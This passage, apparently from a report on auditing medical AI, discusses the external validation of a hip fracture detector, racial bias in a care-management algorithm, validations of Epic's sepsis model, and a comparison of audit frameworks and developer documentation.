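The scoring rule helped the network, though. Radiologists could rate a film as a definite fracture, a likely fracture, likely normal, or normal, and both "likely" ratings meant the patient needed more imaging. Only "definite fracture" counted as finding one, because the team wanted to know whether the network could spare patients the extra scans. When the team also counted "likely fracture", the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, close to the network's. The team notes that this second scoring method does not reflect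 clinical practice.

#### The same operating point at a second hospital

The team then ran the network on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California, without retraining it or changing the threshold of 0.62. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide result, so the network still ranked fractured hips above healthy ones almost every time. But sensitivity fell to 75.0%, because 10 of the 40 fractures scored below the threshold.

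The table applies the results to a hypothetical 1,000 hips, of which 140 have a fracture, matching the 14% prevalence the team found among emergency patients in Adelaide.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fractures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, operating point 0.62 | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6 | 4 |
| Stanford, operating point 0.62 | 75.0% | 100% | 35 | 0 |
| Stanford, operating point 0.0001 | 97.4% | 87.8% | 4 | 105 |

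The Stanford test included only 40 fractures, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 59% to 87%. The network could therefore miss between about 13% and 41% of fractures there. Even 13% would be almost three times the Adelaide rate, and the researchers call the network "clinically unusable" at Stanford with the original setting.

The last row shows the network's performance at a new setting, which the team chose to restore its sensitivity. At that setting, the network would miss few fractures, but more than 40% of its alerts would be false. Its true performance could be worse, because the team chose the setting and tested it on the same 81 films. To use the network, a hospital would have to collect its own X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, choose a setting using some of them and test it on the rest.

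The external validation, rather than the search for failure modes, revealed this problem. Any hospital that tests a product on its own patients could find the same problem if it measures sensitivity at the decision threshold it will use. Reporting only the AUC would have made the network appear to work equally well in both places.

#### Abnormal bones

The audit began with groups the team had chosen in advance. The network did about as well as the radiologists or better in every group by age, sex and fracture location. It did worse on only one fracture type, subtle fractures, where the bone has hardly moved. Its AUC for these was 0.964, compared with 0.982 for the radiologists. There were only nine such cases, so the difference may be due to chance, and the team saw nothing clearly abnormal in the results. But subtle fractures are the main reason doctors need further scans, so a larger test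 of this group would be worthwhile before any hospital relied on the network to avoid those scans.

A radiologist then looked at every error and noticed that several patients had abnormal bones. The team rechecked the 400 films and found six hips with Paget's disease, which makes bone thick and misshapen, or with a severely deformed femoral head, the ball of the hip joint. The network got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. The paper's error counts suggest that these three errors were two missed fractures and the only false alarm in the test.

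The network was wrong on three of six such hips, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88% for its error rate. Even 12% is well above 2.5%, but the interval does not account for the radiologist having chosen this group because of its errors.

A rough calculation still suggests that the weakness is real, though its size is very uncertain. If the network's ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 films, the chance of three or more landing in a given group of six would be about 1 in 4,600. Even if the radiologist had considered a hundred groups of that size, the chance of such a result in at least one would be only about 2%.

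Oakden-Rayner and colleagues stress that such findings are exploratory. Six cases are enough to justify a warning and a larger test, but too few for a risk estimate that a hospital could use in its safety plan.

The radiologist also found that the network had missed a fracture in which the bone had clearly moved out of place, an error a doctor would be unlikely to make. The network's AUC for moderately and severely displaced fractures was 1.000, so the subgroup results did not reveal the error.

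The team used heat maps to look for an explanation. The network seemed to rely mainly on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, part of a smooth curve called Shenton's line that radiologists also check. In the missed case, the broken pieces happened to form a plausible curve, which may be why the network classified the hip as intact. The researchers say they can conclude little from one case.

#### What the team could not test, and what it proposed

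The hospital data did not include race or ethnicity, so the team could not compare the network's performance between ethnic groups. It also lacked the X-ray machine models. The team had excluded hips with metal implants, more than a quarter of those in the original collection, because fractures around implants look different. The software can recognise these hips and leave them out, but a hospital would still need another way to handle those patients.

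The main proposal for the Stanford problem was to set the operating point separately at each new site. For the other risks, the audit report suggests measures such as planning in detail with clinical teams how the network would affect care. The researchers do not report retraining the network on more abnormal bones. They planned a randomised trial next and hoped the audit's findings would inform its design.

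Oakden-Rayner says in the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* that the missed obvious fracture and the errors on abnormal bones "were only detected via audit". That is plausible, since neither appeared in the overall scores or the planned subgroups. The audit shows that the method can find faults, but not that finding them makes care safer, because the network was not yet in clinical use.

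### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems use prediction software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They used the records and the product's risk scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital to compare how ill Black and White patients with the same score were.

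At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This happened because the developer had trained the product to predict the cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients. The product learned this difference and gave Black patients lower scores.

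An auditor who compared the scores with later costs would have found little wrong, because the product predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with the patients' health, which was closer to the hospital's goal. In the terms of the medical algorithmic audit, the product's target did not match its intended impact. An auditor could notice this kind of mismatch during scoping, before any testing, but would need health data to measure how much harm it did.

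The developer first repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The researchers and the developer then tried a new target that combined health with cost. This reduced the bias by 84%, measured as the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score.

That result came from stored data, so it did not itself change which patients got help. In October 2019, New York regulators responded to the study by writing to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the product as Impact Pro. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the regulators wrote that the product "significantly underestimates health needs for black patients". They told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it,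 a demand also described in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. There is little public evidence on whether hospitals later received a version with the better target, or whether more Black patients got help as a result.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs and can quickly kill. Epic Systems, a US company that supplies hospitals with electronic patient records, sells a model that uses those records to warn staff about sepsis. The first version, released in 2018, calculated a risk score for every patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

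Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on past patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

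At an alert threshold of 6, the model produced alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. About 12% of those stays involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them. An alert might have made a difference for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The model identified 183 of these patients, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

#### Why the developer's figures were better

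Part of the difference came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis by when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US public health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients, though he did not think Epic had miscalculated.

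Epic objected that the study did not consider the "required fine tuning" that should happen before a hospital uses the model (MedCity News, 2021). This is a reasonable point about how to use the product, but it also means that a hospital could not rely on the published accuracy figures if it skipped the tuning.

Researchers in a second Michigan study suspected that the first version of Epic's sepsis model was picking up signs that staff were already worried about sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that this version correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only predictions from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The chest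 drain problem was similar, because that model relied on the treatment of a condition that doctors had already recognised.

Other hospitals' results with the first version varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a later study of how to test such models, cites outside validations with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. Given that range, neither Michigan's result nor Epic's was a reliable estimate for every hospital.

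#### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, can be trained on each hospital's own patients, and adopts Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. These changes address several of the criticisms. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), that it had begun developing the new model in February 2021, four months before the 2021 study appeared, so the study's publication cannot have prompted that decision. The study may still have influenced later work or encouraged hospitals to ask for the new version.

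Two large independent tests of the revised model appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays or emergency department visits) at four US health systems, including Michigan. All four had trained the new model on their own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, where the software scored 198,494 encounters without showing the scores to clinicians.

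| Test | Version | AUC | Sensitivity at the chosen operating point | Share of flagged cases with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues, Michigan | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | First | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | Revised | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Revised | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

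The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same patients and definition of sepsis. The revised model did better at every site and threshold, but it still produced many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

The threshold again varied between hospitals. To detect 60% of cases, Michigan needed 14 on a scale of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Even though each hospital had trained the model on its own patients, one that copied another's threshold could get far more false alarms or miss far more cases.

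Epic advises against relying on the new version's scores in the first hour of care unless the result of a routine blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no result. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The sensitivity in the table therefore excludes many patients for whom the product offered no reliable warning.

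Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major ones beyond those they associated with how common sepsis was in each group. They acknowledge that their main results could make the model look more accurate than it was, because clinicians saw the alerts, which could have led them to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. The number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that this effect was small.

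The silent test in Massachusetts avoided this problem, but its overall AUC of 0.89 overstates how well the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without in the group staff are most likely to need help with. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of all sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75.

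The definition of sepsis still mattered. On the same encounters, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a public health definition and 2,366 under one based on hospital quality rules. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. Much of a disagreement between a developer and an auditor can therefore come from using different definitions, so it would help them to agree on one before testing.

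### From a finding to better care

Many health care organisations kept using the first version after Epic released a better one. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 organisations were still running the first version in May 2025, while 78 were running the second. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that by August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. This was four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after the second version's release.

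Switching versions takes work. Mass General Brigham had to match its own records to the model's inputs and train the model on about 250,000 past encounters. Some hospitals may also have had good results with the old version. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, describes a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where both clinicians and pharmacists received the old version's alerts. The alerts led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes, without an increase in harmful treatment.

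This result is compatible with the Michigan one because Michigan measured how well the scores identified sepsis, while MetroHealth measured what happened when staff had a procedure for acting on them. An alert that is often wrong can still help if checking a patient is quick and a pharmacist is ready to send the antibiotics. A more accurate model, meanwhile, may not save lives if staff ignore it. The revised model's improvement in accuracy is well supported, but Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether it reduced deaths, so the benefit to patients is not yet known.

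The wider evidence on Epic's products is similar. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a Northwell Health review that combined 22 outside validations covering 2.3 million patients. The average AUC was 0.65 for the sepsis model and 0.70 for a model that predicts unplanned readmission. Both models, and a third that predicts the need for end-of-life care, performed below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and pointed to the 2026 study of four health systems. That is a fair objection to judging the current sepsis model by these averages, but it is weaker for hospitals that still run the old one.

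Few, if any, audits since the hip fracture example seem to have followed all five stages of the medical algorithmic audit. Recent studies usually cover only part of the process. The Tokyo hospital's test of CXR-AID measured how a commercial product performed on air pockets of different sizes, and Kale and Bajwa searched for failures in research models. Wong, Currey and colleagues call one part of their study a fairness audit, but in it they compared groups chosen in advance and did not search through individual missed cases.

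Even simple subgroup results are uncommon. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI for radiology*, a 2026 review, covers 545 studies of 252 products. Only 77 of the studies (14%) reported performance by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, and the proportion has not risen in recent years.

The reviewers calculated how badly a product could perform in a small group without this being visible in the overall figure. If a product misses 5% of all cases and a group makes up 10% of them, all the misses could be in that group, and the product would then miss half of the group's cases. The six abnormal hips in the hip fracture test made up 1.5% of the films, so the network could have got all six wrong and still had an overall error rate of 2.5%.

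There are some signs that published findings influence what people test for. After Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described the chest drain problem, Annalise-AI checked its own product for it. The University of Adelaide reported in 2022 that the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists was adding audit to its practice standards. Neither example shows whether audits improve patients' health. To measure that, researchers could introduce audits at some hospitals before others and compare missed diagnoses, delays in treatment and harm from false alarms. They would also need to record what each hospital changed after its audit, because a hospital that finds a fault but leaves the product unchanged should not expect any improvement.

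## How do other audit frameworks differ in what they cover?

Several frameworks besides the medical algorithmic audit can be used to check medical AI. Adopting those below is voluntary, but it may help a company meet its legal duties. They differ mainly in what the auditor examines. The framework from two UN agencies, the ITU and the WHO, and a method that Mahajan and colleagues published in 2020 focus on a single product. FUTURE-AI and HEAAL are lists of good practice for the whole life of a product. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so its auditors examine the organisation.

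Some of these frameworks share authors. Liu and Glocker both co-wrote the medical algorithmic audit. Liu also co-wrote the main paper on the ITU/WHO framework, and Glocker helped write FUTURE-AI. Agreement between these frameworks is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### The ITU/WHO framework and its trial audits

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) founded a focus group on AI for health with the World Health Organization (WHO) in July 2018. *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2018) described plans for a central leaderboard for comparing models and minimum scores for different uses, such as supporting a doctor's decision or working autonomously. The group later developed an audit process, and *Machine Learning for Health* (Oala, Murchison and colleagues, 2021) summarised it. The paper's 39 authors included people from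 universities, hospitals, device makers, the WHO and Norway's national audit office.

Oala and colleagues would like an independent body, perhaps one appointed by a government, to carry out the audits. Developers can also use the methods for their own quality control. An audit has three parts:

- Technical validation tests the model and its data, including how it handles altered inputs, whether it works equally well for different groups and whether the labels are reliable.
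- Clinical evaluation covers whether the test patients resemble the intended ones, and whether the product is useful and cost-effective in a real clinical pathway.
- Regulatory assessment compares the product with the laws and standards that apply to it. The focus group wrote a checklist for this, with priority items for auditors who are short of time.

The auditors put the results on a standard report card, together with the developer's answers to a questionnaire.

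*ML4H Auditing* (Oala, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) describes the focus group's trial audits of three models: one for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one for Alzheimer's disease in brain measurements and one for signs of leukaemia in images of white blood cells. The developers sent their models and data to a team of test engineers, who studied the material, ran the tests, discussed the results with the developers and filled in the report cards.

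Some of the most serious problems were mismatches between a model and its intended use. The retinal model's developers wanted to detect disease early, but the model only separated normal images from diseased ones, so its results did not show whether it could detect early disease. The Alzheimer's model distinguished people with the disease from people with normal cognition. Its developers had excluded 1,472 of the 2,254 records in two research collections because the patients had mild cognitive impairment or some other status. Doctors often need the most help with such borderline patients, and the model did much worse when the developers started to include them. The developers had not mentioned the exclusion in the questionnaire, so a paper review alone could have missed it.

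The engineers also compared error rates between groups, using the ratio

disparity = miss rate in the group ÷ miss rate in the largest group.

The engineers called a result unfair if the ratio was below 0.8 or above 1.25. The Alzheimer's model missed 15% of cases in one research collection and 31% in the other, a ratio of about 2. The rule ignores group size. It also flagged people in their fifties, for whom the model missed half the cases, but that group had only seven people, including those without the disease. The engineers appear to have calculated the confidence intervals from everyone in each group. A miss rate depends only on the people who have the disease, so the intervals understate the uncertainty.

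The robustness tests show how much an audit's findings depend on the auditor's judgement. The engineers altered the retinal images in 16 ways and described the model as highly robust to motion blur, but their figures imply that its average error rate rose from 22% on the original images to about 51% on the blurred ones. Another auditor could reasonably have called that a failure. The engineers acknowledge that some alterations, such as simulated frost, were unsuitable for medical images.

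Missing material limited all three audits. The leukaemia data had no patient details, so the engineers could not compare groups. The Alzheimer's developers had not set aside any test data, so the engineers retrained the model on three-quarters of the records and tested this substitute, not the original, on the rest. The audits also left out data quality, clinical validation and how well the models would work in new settings. An ITU plan for a second round includes clinical, regulatory and ethical requirements as well as technical ones.

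The first round is good evidence that outsiders can find real weaknesses in a model using this framework. But the organisers chose models whose developers were able to share them, so the trials provide little evidence about how an auditor would fare with an unwilling company.

### Reading every failure with the vendor

Mahajan and colleagues, a team in New Delhi, describe a narrower and more practical method. Radiologists work with the vendor to test a product on cases the software has never seen. They carefully select and label these cases, examine the false alarms and missed cases in depth, and then test the product in real use. The team presented this as the way it already worked with vendors.

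The slowest part is the error review. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) quotes Mahajan and colleagues, who write that a radiologist and a data scientist "need to sit together for hours at end" and read every case the software got wrong. At its lowest operating point, Annalise Enterprise would make 1,162 errors on the hypothetical 10,000 films, nearly all of them false alarms. At two minutes per film, two people would each need about 39 hours to review them. At the highest operating point, the product would make 342 errors, and the review would take each person about 11 hours.

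Purkayastha, Trivedi and Gichoya (2020), in *Failures Hiding in Success for Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, agree that such reviews are difficult and expensive, partly because the two professions have to learn each other's language. They still want researchers to report the reviews, because people otherwise tend to learn of failures through personal experience or social media. One failure they cite is a pneumothorax detector that relied on chest drains, as the ChestX-ray14 network did.

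Liu and colleagues adopted a similar error review but placed it after a risk ranking, which helps an auditor with limited time decide where to look first. Mahajan and colleagues put more emphasis on testing in real use. The main records from their method are the labelled test set and the reviewed errors. Without a common format such as the ITU/WHO report card, hospitals would struggle to compare two products that different teams audited this way.

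### FUTURE-AI and HEAAL: good practice for the whole life of a product

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline from 117 experts in 50 countries, lists 30 practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. According to an earlier version (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), the group chose the principles from a review of the literature and then drafted recommendations. Over two years, the experts voted and commented on the recommendations in seven rounds, a process known as a modified Delphi survey.

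Among the design practices, *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, highlights defining the intended use and users' requirements, taking account of how hospitals differ in patients, equipment and computer systems. Among the practices for products already in use, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, highlights continuous checks on inputs and outputs, records of predictions and clinical decisions, user training, and periodic audits to detect declining performance.

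FUTURE-AI is mainly a guide to building and running a product well, and an audit is one of its 30 practices. A developer or hospital can work through it without an outside auditor. The individual practices produce the records, such as a log of predictions or a risk file. The evidence for the guideline is agreement among a large and varied group of experts, which is a good reason to take the practices seriously but does not show that products built this way fail less often.

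The Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL) framework has the narrower aim of helping hospitals avoid products that would widen health inequalities. The Health AI Partnership, a US network of health care organisations and other groups, published it in 2024. Its members developed it from a workshop on real cases with clinical, operational, technical and regulatory leaders.

With HEAAL, the hospital's own staff do the assessment. They consider accountability, fairness, fitness for purpose, reliability and validity, and transparency at eight decision points, from choosing a problem to updating or retiring the product. HEAAL has 37 procedures for a product the hospital already uses and 34 for a new one. Each procedure lists the people who should take part and the data they need, so the hospital has a record of its reasoning at every decision point.

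Starting with the problem is useful because some unfairness comes from the purpose of a product. For example, hospital staff who first asked whether cost was a fair measure of need could have questioned Impact Pro, the care-management product, before buying it. But the published testing of HEAAL was preliminary and did not establish whether hospitals that use it have smaller inequalities. Completing more than 30 procedures for one product is also a lot of work for a small hospital.

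Unlike these frameworks, reporting guidelines set out what a study report should include. TRIPOD+AI does this for studies of prediction models, and DECIDE-AI for early clinical studies of AI that supports decisions. Some items overlap with an audit. For example, Liu and colleagues note that CONSORT-AI, which covers reports of clinical trials, requires an analysis of the AI's errors. But meeting every item shows only that the report is complete. The product could still miss half its cases, and the guidelines would not require anyone to look for further failures or fix the reported ones.

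### Auditing an organisation instead of a product

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023 after national delegations agreed on the text. It applies to organisations in any industry that build or use AI.

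An organisation that adopts the standard writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and carries out internal audits. It also writes a statement of applicability, which explains why it uses or omits each of the standard's controls. If it wants a certificate, it hires an outside certification body, whose auditors interview staff and check samples of the records. They normally return every year and repeat the full assessment every three years. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were among the early companies to obtain certificates, though neither mainly makes medical products.

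The auditors check whether the organisation meets the standard and follows its own procedures. They may read a product's test report as evidence that testing took place, but they do not normally repeat the tests. A product auditor instead tests the product on new cases and looks at the organisation mainly to explain what went wrong.

A certified organisation could still ship a faulty product. Suppose a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wants to sell the hip fracture network. The company's procedure requires a test on at least 400 X-rays, a sensitivity of at least 90% and a manager's signature. The network passes in Adelaide with a sensitivity of 95.5%, the manager signs, and the certification auditors find the records in order. The company then sells the network with its threshold fixed at 0.62, and at a hospital like Stanford it misses a quarter of the fractures.

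A product audit at the second hospital could reveal this fault by testing the network on 81 X-rays. A thorough certification auditor might also ask why the procedure requires a test at only one site, but there is no guarantee of this. The certificate still gives some assurance, which a hospital cannot get from testing the network, that the company records complaints, investigates them and changes its procedure. This could prevent the same mistake in its next product.

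*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) discusses the underlying weakness, which is that an auditor who only checks a product against the developer's definition of quality will not find blind spots in its design. Developers usually have their own definition, and they can choose from more than 20 performance measures, many of which conflict. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest that developers write out a structured argument for why the system is good enough to use. The auditor can then challenge its assumptions and evidence, and design new tests where the developer's are inadequate. For the hip fracture network, the auditor might challenge the assumption that a threshold chosen in Adelaide would suit other hospitals.

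Certified makers of other medical devices have sold faulty products. TÜV Rheinland, a German assessment company, had certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. PIP had hidden this from the auditors, whereas the company in the hip fracture example is honest. In both cases, though, auditors who rely on a company's records can miss a fault that a direct test of the product would reveal.

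Other voluntary schemes, including the Joint Commission's guidance for US hospitals and accreditation by the US body URAC, also focus largely on how organisations govern their AI.

### Coverage by stage

The table shows what each framework covers from design to monitoring. An entry means that the framework includes the activity, not that there is good evidence it works.

| Framework | Design | Development | Deployment | Monitoring |
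|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical algorithmic audit (Liu and colleagues) | Intended use, intended impact and ranked risks | Data descriptions, error analysis, subgroup and adversarial tests | Map of the clinical task; human checks or limits on use | Hard stop thresholds and repeat audits |
| ITU/WHO | Questionnaire on intended use; regulatory checklist | Tests of accuracy, bias, robustness and explanations | Clinical evaluation, which the first trials left out | Included, but methods need more work |
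| Mahajan and colleagues | Not a focus | Tests on unseen cases and review of every error | Test in real use | No separate stage |
| FUTURE-AI | Intended use, users' needs and differences between sites | Checks for bias and robustness | User training and records of use | Checks on inputs and outputs; periodic audits |
| HEAAL | Choice of problem and its effect on equity | Evidence of safety, effectiveness and fairness | Workflow design and rollout | Monitoring by the hospital; updating or retiring the product |
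| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI policy, risk and impact assessments | Procedures for development and testing | Assigned roles and operating procedures | Internal audits, management reviews and corrections |

FUTURE-AI, HEAAL and ISO/IEC 42001 cover every stage but leave the organisation to work out much of the detailed testing. The ITU/WHO framework and the method of Mahajan and colleagues offer more direct ways to find a fault in a particular model but are less useful once the product is in routine use. The medical algorithmic audit includes detailed tests and covers every stage, but its best-known example, the hip fracture audit, ended before deployment and so did not put the last two columns into practice.

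### Do auditors examine the workflow or only the model?

A good model can still fail patients if it does not fit the systems and people around it. Davis and colleagues reviewed audits that examine this fit, which they call system integration audits. They screened 4,259 documents from searches up to late 2024 and kept 58. About a third of the 58 were about health care, the most common field. They include the medical algorithmic audit, the ITU/WHO trials and the method of Mahajan and colleagues.

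They distinguish three places where a connection can fail. The first is between parts of one system, as when patient records reach a diagnostic model in the wrong format. The second is between the system and its surroundings, including how doctors use its recommendations to decide whom to treat first. The third is between two AI systems, for example when a language model summarises a patient's record and a second model uses the summary to predict risk.

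Many of the audits nominally extend beyond the model. Of the documents, 52% cover the setting where people use the system, and 78% cover its wider social and technical surroundings. But they most often assess technical performance (69%). Only 7% assess oversight, meaning whether people have clear authority over decisions, and 10% assess whether the connected parts are compatible. The reviewers also criticise researchers who measure only a model's sensitivity and similar metrics, then describe the result as the performance of a whole system.

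These percentages probably make AI audits in general look broader than they are, because the reviewers kept only documents that covered more than the model. The review cites a separate study of responsible AI measures, in which more than 57% applied to the model and only 3% to the full system. About two-thirds of the 58 documents propose an approach instead of applying an existing one, and nearly three-quarters rely on internal auditing. The review left out ISO standards, so its findings do not apply to ISO/IEC 42001.

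The medical frameworks show the same gap between plans and tests. Oala and colleagues include clinical usefulness in their framework, but its first trials tested only models and data. Liu and colleagues ask auditors to map the whole clinical task, yet their three testing methods mostly use the product's outputs. An auditor could complete all three without measuring whether staff respond to a correct alert. Mahajan and colleagues' method includes a test in real use, and HEAAL makes workflow design a separate decision. Both come closer to examining the workflow, though neither has strong published evidence that it prevents harm.

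Davis and colleagues compare this situation with aviation, where integration audits are mandatory. Independent auditors follow a recognised standard and test for faults in the system as a whole. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to the incident analyses the reviewers cite, Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. The crashes show that mandatory audits do not catch everything and that testing software apart from the people who operate it is not enough.

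A hospital can test the workflow without access to the model. For the hypothetical CT product, staff could sample scans that show bleeding and record when the radiographer took each scan, when the product flagged it, when a radiologist opened it and when the doctor got the phone call. If the product flagged a scan within a minute but nobody opened it for two hours, the problem might be the queue display or the night rota, and retraining the model would not help. The hospital would need to combine time records from the scanner, the product, the reading queue and the phone system, and different departments or suppliers may hold these records.

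## Which documents does the developer produce?

Only the developer knows how it chose the training data, what it tested and which risks it accepted. It records this in documents written between the first design and the first sale, and outsiders normally see only some of them. The table lists the documents for the hypothetical CT product, which moves head scans with suspected bleeding up the radiologist's queue.

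| Stage | Document | Who normally sees it outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Intended use statement | Anyone |
| Design | Risk management file | Regulators and notified bodies |
| Development | Datasheet | Nobody, unless the developer shares it |
| Development | Data flow diagram | Regulators, and sometimes a buyer's IT staff |
| Development | Model card | Buyers, or anyone if the developer publishes it |
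| Development | Design history file | Regulators' inspectors |
| Development | Test reports | Regulators; others see summaries or journal articles |
| Release | Clinical evaluation | Notified bodies |
| Release | Instructions for use | Buyers and users |
| Release | Post-market surveillance plan | Regulators and notified bodies |

Practice varies, and a hospital can make access to any of these documents a condition of buying the product.

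### Design: the intended use and the risks

The developer starts with the intended use statement, which the hospital later checks during scoping. According to the FDA guidance that Liu and colleagues quote, the statement should describe the disease, the patient population, and any differences related to gender, race or ethnicity. Liu and colleagues would also include the care setting, the users and the degree of human oversight.

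This statement affects how strictly regulators control a device's design, as Raji and colleagues explain. An auditor can compare the statement with the developer's advertising and training materials to check whether the company encourages buyers to use the product for more than its stated purpose.

The developer also opens a risk management file, usually following ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. One entry for the CT product might contain:

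- Hazard: the product does not flag a scan with a thin bleed.
- Dangerous situation: the scan waits overnight behind flagged scans.
- Possible harm: brain damage or death as the bleed grows.
- Control: the queue moves any scan to the top after 60 minutes unread.
- Evidence: in a test with simulated scans, the queue moved every overdue scan.
- Remaining risk: a delay of about an hour.

The FMEA can supply many of these entries, but the file also has to cover harm the product can cause when it works as designed. For example, if the CT product correctly moves ten scans with bleeding to the top of the queue, a patient with a blocked artery in the brain may wait longer.

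The file shows an auditor which dangers the developer foresaw and why it accepted those that remain. ISO 14971 ranks the types of control: safer design first, then protective measures such as the 60-minute rule, then warnings to users. If the only control for a serious risk is a sentence in the manual, the auditor should ask why the developer could not use a stronger one. Hospitals rarely see the whole file, but they can ask for the list of remaining risks. In England, the developer also uses the file to prepare the safety case it gives the hospital.

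### Development: the datasheet and what its gaps predict

The datasheet describes the data behind the model. The idea comes from electronics, where a datasheet gives a component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, as Raji and colleagues explain. The invented entries below describe the CT product's training and test scans.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Where do the scans come from? | 24,000 scans from three university hospitals in one country, 2018–2023 |
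| How many show bleeding? | 4,800 (20%); thickness of the bleed not recorded |
| How old were the patients? | 18–49: 35%; 50–69: 40%; 70–84: 22%; 85 or over: 3% |
| Who labelled the scans? | A program extracted labels from radiologists' written reports; a radiologist checked 500 |
| Which scans did the team leave out? | Scans blurred by movement, and patients with earlier brain surgery |
| How did the hospitals record ethnicity? | Not known, so the developer cannot vouch for the quality of these data |

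The last entry adapts a label proposed in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*. Under that proposal, developers would ideally describe the collection method, for example that patients reported their own ethnicity on a form. If developers don't know the method, they should say so on the label.

A reader can predict one failure mode from the age entry. Only 720 of the scans come from patients aged 85 or over, and if a fifth of those show bleeding, the developer has 144 examples. The brain shrinks with age, which leaves more room for blood to collect slowly around it, and blood that is a week or two old can look much like brain tissue on CT. A model trained on few such cases may miss them.

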